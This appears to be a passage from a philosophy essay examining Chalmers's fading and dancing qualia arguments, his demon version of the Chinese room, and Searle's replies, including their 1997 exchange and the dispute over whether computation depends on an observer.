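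Chalmers has the switch replace a tenth of the brain so that the subject stays the same person. Replacing half might create a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change. With steps of a tenth, the argument cannot exclude a slight shift made up of ten unnoticeable changes, say from one dark red to a slightly darker one. Chalmers thinks steps of a fifth or a quarter might be acceptable, but these would still allow a shift made up of four or five such changes. He replies that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the visual cortex, so one switch could cover the whole shift.

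Chalmers also argues that if experience depended on material, it might already be "dancing" in all of us, changing without our noticing, because the molecules in our brains change constantly while their functions stay the same. We dismiss this worry because we assume we would notice a significant change in our experience, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that a subject's experience can change without his experiencing the change, and that step 5 confuses the two. They call the subject CarboBob when his original visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when a silicon copy is. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and SiliBob sees it as blue. To experience a change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue with a memory of red. But they think we remember how something looked by reusing some of the mechanisms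 we saw it with. If so, SiliBob also remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell it has always been blue.

They support this by imagining a switch that replaces the whole brain instantly. The new brain would be in the same state whether or not an earlier brain had existed, so it could not access the earlier brain's experiences.

The best reply to this second case is that Chalmers replaces at most a tenth of the brain, whereas a complete replacement plausibly creates someone new. In the original case, the other nine-tenths of the brain carries on, and the subject is awake and attentive throughout. Van Heuveln and colleagues answer that we cannot settle whether the subject is one individual or two without begging the question, since we can reasonably identify individuals by either their material or their organization.

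Their point about memory does not depend on that dispute. Chalmers can fairly reply that it explains how a striking change would go unnoticed but doesn't make that result less strange. But we expect people to notice such changes because their memories normally stay fixed while their experiences change. If the switch alters both together, ordinary life gives us little guidance about what they would notice. In 1996 Chalmers found the dancing argument more convincing than the fading argument, even against absent qualia, though Mogensen notes that he later judged the fading argument stronger.

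### A demon who is too slow

The dancing argument has a further difficulty when the second circuit contains a single demon. At one slip a second, he would need about 3,200 years to update 10^11 slips once. Even a tenth of the brain would take him about 320 years, but the surrounding neurons need its signals within milliseconds. Nobody could expect a living brain to work normally when connected to such a circuit.

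One solution is a very fast demon, but the laws of nature limit his speed, and the argument is about what those laws allow. Suppose the slips lie where the neurons were, about 23 micrometres apart in a brain of 1.2 litres, and he visits each one every millisecond. He would have to travel at roughly three-quarters of the speed of light to cover a tenth of the brain, and at nearly eight times the speed of light to cover all of it. He could cover the whole brain only if the slips were much closer together or the rounds took longer.

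Chalmers answers that we can perform the experiment on a slowed-down or sped-up version of the system. At most, he says, speed might be the only change that could alter experience while preserving organization, which would be quite arbitrary.

Living neurons would not survive being slowed down this much, but chips might. To get to a whole nation of people doing the neurons' work, Chalmers starts with a silicon copy of the brain, spreads it out, slows it down, and then replaces the chips with people. The same steps could produce the Chinese room. Its inputs would have to slow down too, because otherwise the apple would rot before the first round was complete.

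The fading argument can test what happens to experience as the system slows, because it allows speed to change in small steps. If experience faded along the way, some slow version would be as wrong about its own experience as Joe is. The switch cannot test this, because a brain cannot alternate between a slow circuit and a fast one. The case for experience in a slow room therefore depends on the fading argument and is open to the same doubts about how wrong Joe could be.

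### Removing what never happens

The computer scientist Mark Bishop used gradual replacement to argue against the view that computation can be enough for experience. In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (2002), he considers a robot that supposedly has experiences because of the program it runs. Over a limited period with fixed inputs, the robot uses only some of its possible responses. Bishop imagines removing the others one by one. The robot still goes through exactly the same states during that period, so he asks why its experience should fade. If the experience does not fade, a system that can only step through one fixed sequence would have it too, and so might any simple device that steps through a matching sequence. Bishop finds this absurd and rejects the original assumption that running the program was enough.

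The three-cell brain shows what he removes. Cell C turns on if A or B was on. In the run that starts from (1,0,0), A or B is on at every tick, so C never responds to both being off. If we remove that response, C turns on at every tick regardless of A and B. The run is unchanged, but if someone switched A and B off, only the original C would turn off.

Chalmers can reply that each removal changes the functional organization, which includes what the system would do in situations that never arise. The principle of organizational invariance therefore does not imply that the stripped robot has the original experience. He also says that a table of ready-made answers might behave like a person without making a person's judgments, so it need not contain a subject who is wrong about what he feels. Bishop's robot loses abilities at each step, and if its judgments depend on those abilities, it gradually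 loses its judgments too. Its experience could then fade without the robot being wrong about what it feels, as Joe is.

This reply is consistent, but it implies that two systems could pass through the same states and give the same reports for an hour, yet differ in experience because of responses that neither ever used. In the room, a demon who copied old values from a recording would write the same marks on the same slips as one who followed the rules. Chalmers's argument would give us reason to attribute the speaker's experience only to the room with the rule-following demon, who would have written different marks if the input had been different.

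## What the argument says to Searle, and Searle's answers

If experience survives the replacement, defenders of the systems reply have a reason they lacked in 1980 to believe that the man and his papers together have a mind. To answer them, Searle has to reject a premise of the fading argument or accept that a subject like Joe could exist, because calling the conclusion ridiculous is no longer enough.

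### Where to look for the experience

Chalmers thinks the room seems mindless partly because Searle's description leads us to picture a heap of symbols and a man slowly shuffling them. But the slips are more than a heap because, unlike marks on a printout, they affect one another through the demon.

Chalmers argues that looking for the experience of red in the demon confuses levels. The demon carries influences between slips of paper as synapses carry them between neurons, and nobody expects a synapse to experience red.

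The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Chalmers's demon and describes a related case. A disease destroys the neurons of a man called Otto one at a time, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that Searle operates by radio from the Chinese room. When neighbouring cells stimulate an artificial neuron, a light goes on in the room, and Searle moves valves and switches as his program directs. Nobody would expect Otto's experiences to turn up in Searle's mind after the first replacement, and it is hard to see why they would after the millionth. So if Searle truthfully reports that he sees only lights and valves, we learn nothing about Otto's experiences.

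The philosopher David Cole made a similar point in 1984 by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. Since none of them understood English, they would find it implausible that together they produced a mind that did, and they would be wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose rejected this kind of reply. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that their work would produce an understanding that did not affect their own minds. This is Searle's intuition on a larger scale, and Penrose would still have to explain what happens to the Chinese speaker as demons replace the neurons.

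Jerry Fodor, who defended computational theories of mind, offered another reply in 1991. He proposed that a system runs a program only if its symbols cause one another directly, with no person in between. On this view, Searle's room does not run the program, so it is not a counterexample to strong AI. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Chalmers cannot use Fodor's reply, because the last stage of his own argument has a demon acting between the symbols.

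### When the demon memorizes everything

Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorize the rules and symbols. Chalmers responds with another series of small steps, in which the demon uses a "supermemory module" to gradually memorize the rules and slips, and updates the remembered values instead of the paper ones. The values still affect one another in the same pattern, so the fading and dancing arguments apply again. At the end, the memory module has the organization of the Chinese speaker's brain, while the demon's own thoughts depend on a different organization. Chalmers describes the result as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space".

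Searle had inferred that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. Cole adds that if people outside the room asked in Chinese how tall the speaker was or what he had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle. The same program might also produce answers in Korean that described different memories and included a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if a mind understood the questions, it would not be the operator's. Chalmers's series of small steps is meant to show that there is such a mind.

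The series depends heavily on the memory module. Each element of a CSA needs its own region of the system, but ordinary human memory may not store each symbol in a separate place. If it doesn't, a man who memorized the slips might not have the required organization. The module is more like a filing cabinet inside the demon's head, with a separate place for each symbol. The doubt about ordinary memory is also a problem for Searle, because his story requires the man to keep running the same program after memorizing it.

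### One program is enough

A single program that is sufficient for a mind would refute Searle. Chalmers's program simulates a brain, so a critic might say that he has defended only a weak version of strong AI, tied to the details of biology. Chalmers answers that the brain simulation is "the thin end of the wedge". If a demon and some paper can support a mind separate from the demon's in this case, the operator's ignorance of Chinese no longer counts against any other program.

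But it doesn't count in their favour either. Chalmers leaves open which other programs would produce experience. His argument applies to a program only if something conscious can be turned into it by a series of small steps that keep the organization intact throughout. No such series leads from a Chinese speaker to Roger Schank's story programs, so Chalmers could agree with Searle that those programs understood nothing. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland and Andy Clark did agree with Searle about programs of that type, though they thought he was wrong about networks that work more like brains.

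Chalmers's argument also does not apply to a program that merely gives the same answers as a Chinese speaker, or to the large language models that the encyclopedia discusses, since these learn from text and do not copy anyone's neurons. It gives no reason to think that such systems have experience or that they lack it.

### Recipes, cakes and digestion

In the same section of the book, Chalmers answers two other arguments. Searle presented one of them in 1984, and Chalmers replies with a parody:

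| Searle's argument | Chalmers's parody |
|---|---|
| Programs are syntactic. | Recipes are syntactic. |
| Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. | Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness. |
| Minds have semantics. | Cakes are crumbly. |
| So implementing a program is not sufficient for a mind. | So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for a cake. |

In both columns, the premises are about a written text, but the conclusion is about what happens when someone carries out its instructions. A written program is purely syntactic, but running it is a physical process, and Chalmers thinks it is much less clear that such a process could not have meaning.

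The parody exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but its comparison of programs to recipes is imperfect. A recipe specifies flour and butter, which help make the cake crumbly, whereas a program can run on any suitable material. Searle made a similar point in 2010, saying that when we say two systems run the same program, we ignore what they are made of, and so leave out the biological powers by which brains cause thought. Chalmers can reply that systems running the same program share a pattern of causes and effects, but he needs the fading and dancing arguments to show that this pattern is enough.

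The other argument is that a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, so we have no reason to expect a simulated mind to be a real one. Chalmers answers that a simulated X is a real X when being X depends only on functional organization. A simulation of a system with a causal loop, for example, has a causal loop itself. Digestion also depends on what the parts are made of. If we gradually replaced the chemicals in a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the organization would remain but the system would no longer digest anything.

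We can use this rule to predict what a simulated mind would be like only if we already know that experience depends on organization alone. The stomach example also shows why Chalmers needs an argument specifically about minds. Digestion would fade during the replacement, and nobody would find that strange, because a stomach, unlike Joe, has no beliefs about itself that could be wrong.

### The 1997 exchange

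Searle (1997) reviewed *The Conscious Mind* in "Consciousness & the Philosophers", published in The New York Review of Books on 6 March 1997. He discussed fading and dancing qualia but not the demons. He asked readers to imagine chips replacing his brain and producing sentences such as "I fell in love with you at first sight", with no more feeling than a tape recorder. He took this to show that organization does not logically guarantee consciousness. Chalmers agrees, but the two disagree about what the laws of nature allow.

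Searle said that Chalmers had begged the question. Suppose someone builds a robot that behaves as if it were conscious but has nothing like the brain structures that cause consciousness. Searle said it would have the organization without the experience, and that Chalmers had not shown this to be impossible. But a robot can behave like a person without sharing a person's organization. If it does share that organization, a series of small steps connects it to a conscious brain, and Searle does not say what happens to experience along the way.

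He also cited patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, some of whom are fully conscious but so paralysed that doctors think they are brain-dead. In his letter to the editors, Chalmers replied that his principle covers only systems that function identically, and these patients function differently from healthy people. The magazine printed the letter on 15 May with a response from Searle, who said that the patients have the same functional organization as unconscious people, since their physical behaviour is the same. Chalmers's argument is much stronger. As he pointed out in a longer answer on his website, functional organization includes what happens inside the head, and a great deal happens in a paralysed patient's head that does not happen in an unconscious person's.

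Searle's more serious objection concerns the word "notice". Chalmers had written that if his principle were false, there could be massive changes in experience that a subject would never notice. In *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), Searle replies that "notice" here means only the behaviour of noticing, which cannot change if the organization stays the same. If the word means conscious noticing, Chalmers has to show that this cannot change either, and Searle says Chalmers gives no argument for it.

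Chalmers did have an argument, and Searle never addressed it. In 1992 Searle had imagined a patient who is horrified to find himself going blind. Chalmers answered that this horror would require new beliefs that matched no change in how the patient's brain functioned. Searle is right that Chalmers needs a link between conscious judgment and organization, but Searle could have attacked that link in another way. His review held that only systems capable of consciousness have any psychology. Perhaps, then, a subject's judgments would fade along with his experience. He would neither notice that he was going blind nor firmly believe that he could see, and he would keep producing sentences but mean them less and less.

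This idea, which Searle did not develop, would avoid both the horrified patient and Chalmers's Joe. It works less well against the dancing argument, in which at least nine-tenths of the brain stays the same and should still be able to form judgments.

In much of the rest of the exchange, Searle and Chalmers restate their disagreement. Searle mocked Chalmers for accepting that the population of China could be conscious as a unit if its members did the work of neurons. Chalmers answered that if a trillion interacting neurons can produce consciousness, it is not especially absurd that a trillion chips or people could too. Searle repeated that brains cause consciousness. Chalmers called this a "mantra" and said it was compatible with all his views, because it does not imply that only brains do.

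Searle's account of causal powers has the same weakness. He argued that anything other than a brain that causes consciousness must have powers at least equal to the minimum a brain needs to cause it, just as a diesel engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. Chalmers called this true but trivial. We can measure an engine's power without knowing what it runs on, but we have no such measure for consciousness, so we cannot use the comparison to determine whether the slips and the demon have enough of whatever consciousness requires.

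Searle also conceded that if we can build an artificial heart, we might in principle build an artificial brain that causes consciousness, which brings his position closer to Chalmers's. He said we should first study the brain's synapses, peptides and ion channels, and might later find more general principles that let us leave out the biology. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is a proposal of that kind. Searle thought no one, including Chalmers, yet had the evidence for one, while Chalmers thought the replacement cases already supported his.

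### Does computation depend on an observer?

By the 1990s, Searle had a more radical objection to strong AI. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. On this view, a system computes only in relation to someone who interprets it as computing. If that is right, strong AI either has no definite meaning or implies that minds are everywhere, including in the wall.

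Chalmers's test for implementing a CSA excludes the wall. A system that runs WordStar must be disposed to respond correctly to every key, including those that nobody presses. The wall's molecules might happen to match one session at the keyboard, but they would not have moved in the right way if the typist had pressed something else. Chalmers accepts that every system implements some trivial computations, such as an automaton with a single state, but denies that every system implements the complex ones. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he also rejects the philosopher Hilary Putnam's similar attempt to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton.

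Searle did not think a stricter definition would help. The philosopher John Preston explains Searle's deeper argument that computation is defined in terms of syntax, and that syntax itself depends on an observer because nothing in physics makes a mark a symbol. Endicott (2020), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, quotes Searle as saying that syntactic states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder".

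Chalmers can accept this about symbols and keep his argument, because the demons' work need not involve any. His argument depends on changes to one slip causing changes to others in a definite pattern, whether or not anyone reads the marks as symbols. To block this reply, Searle has to say that functional organization also depends on an observer, as he did in the 1997 exchange. He said that something is a thermostat only to someone who can use or interpret it as one, and that without observers everything has some functional organization or other.

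Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, but that does not make mass an empty notion. The sun's strong gravity depends on its particular, very large mass, and experience would likewise depend on a particular organization that few systems have. Searle's example also concerns a different sense of "function". Whether a metal strip is a thermostat may depend on what people use it for, but it bends when heated regardless. Chalmers's definition of functional organization concerns only facts like the bending, which do not depend on use.

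An observer still has some choice about how to group a system's physical states. Imagine a gate that receives two voltages, each low, medium or high. It gives a low voltage if both are low, a high one if both are high, and a medium one otherwise. If we count medium as "on", the gate's output is on whenever at least one input is on, so it computes OR. If we count medium as "off", the output is on only when both inputs are on, so it is also correct to say that the gate computes AND.

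Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, discusses systems that implement several automata at once in this way. On Chalmers's view, such a system might have several minds, and Shagrir thinks this undermines the claim that computation is sufficient for a mind. Choosing one description changes nothing in the gate, so the observer does not create either computation. Chalmers has also already accepted two minds in one head, in the case of the demon who memorizes everything, but that demon had to learn billions of symbols to acquire the second mind. If Shagrir is right, a single set of physical parts could support two minds with nothing added, because its states can be grouped in two ways.
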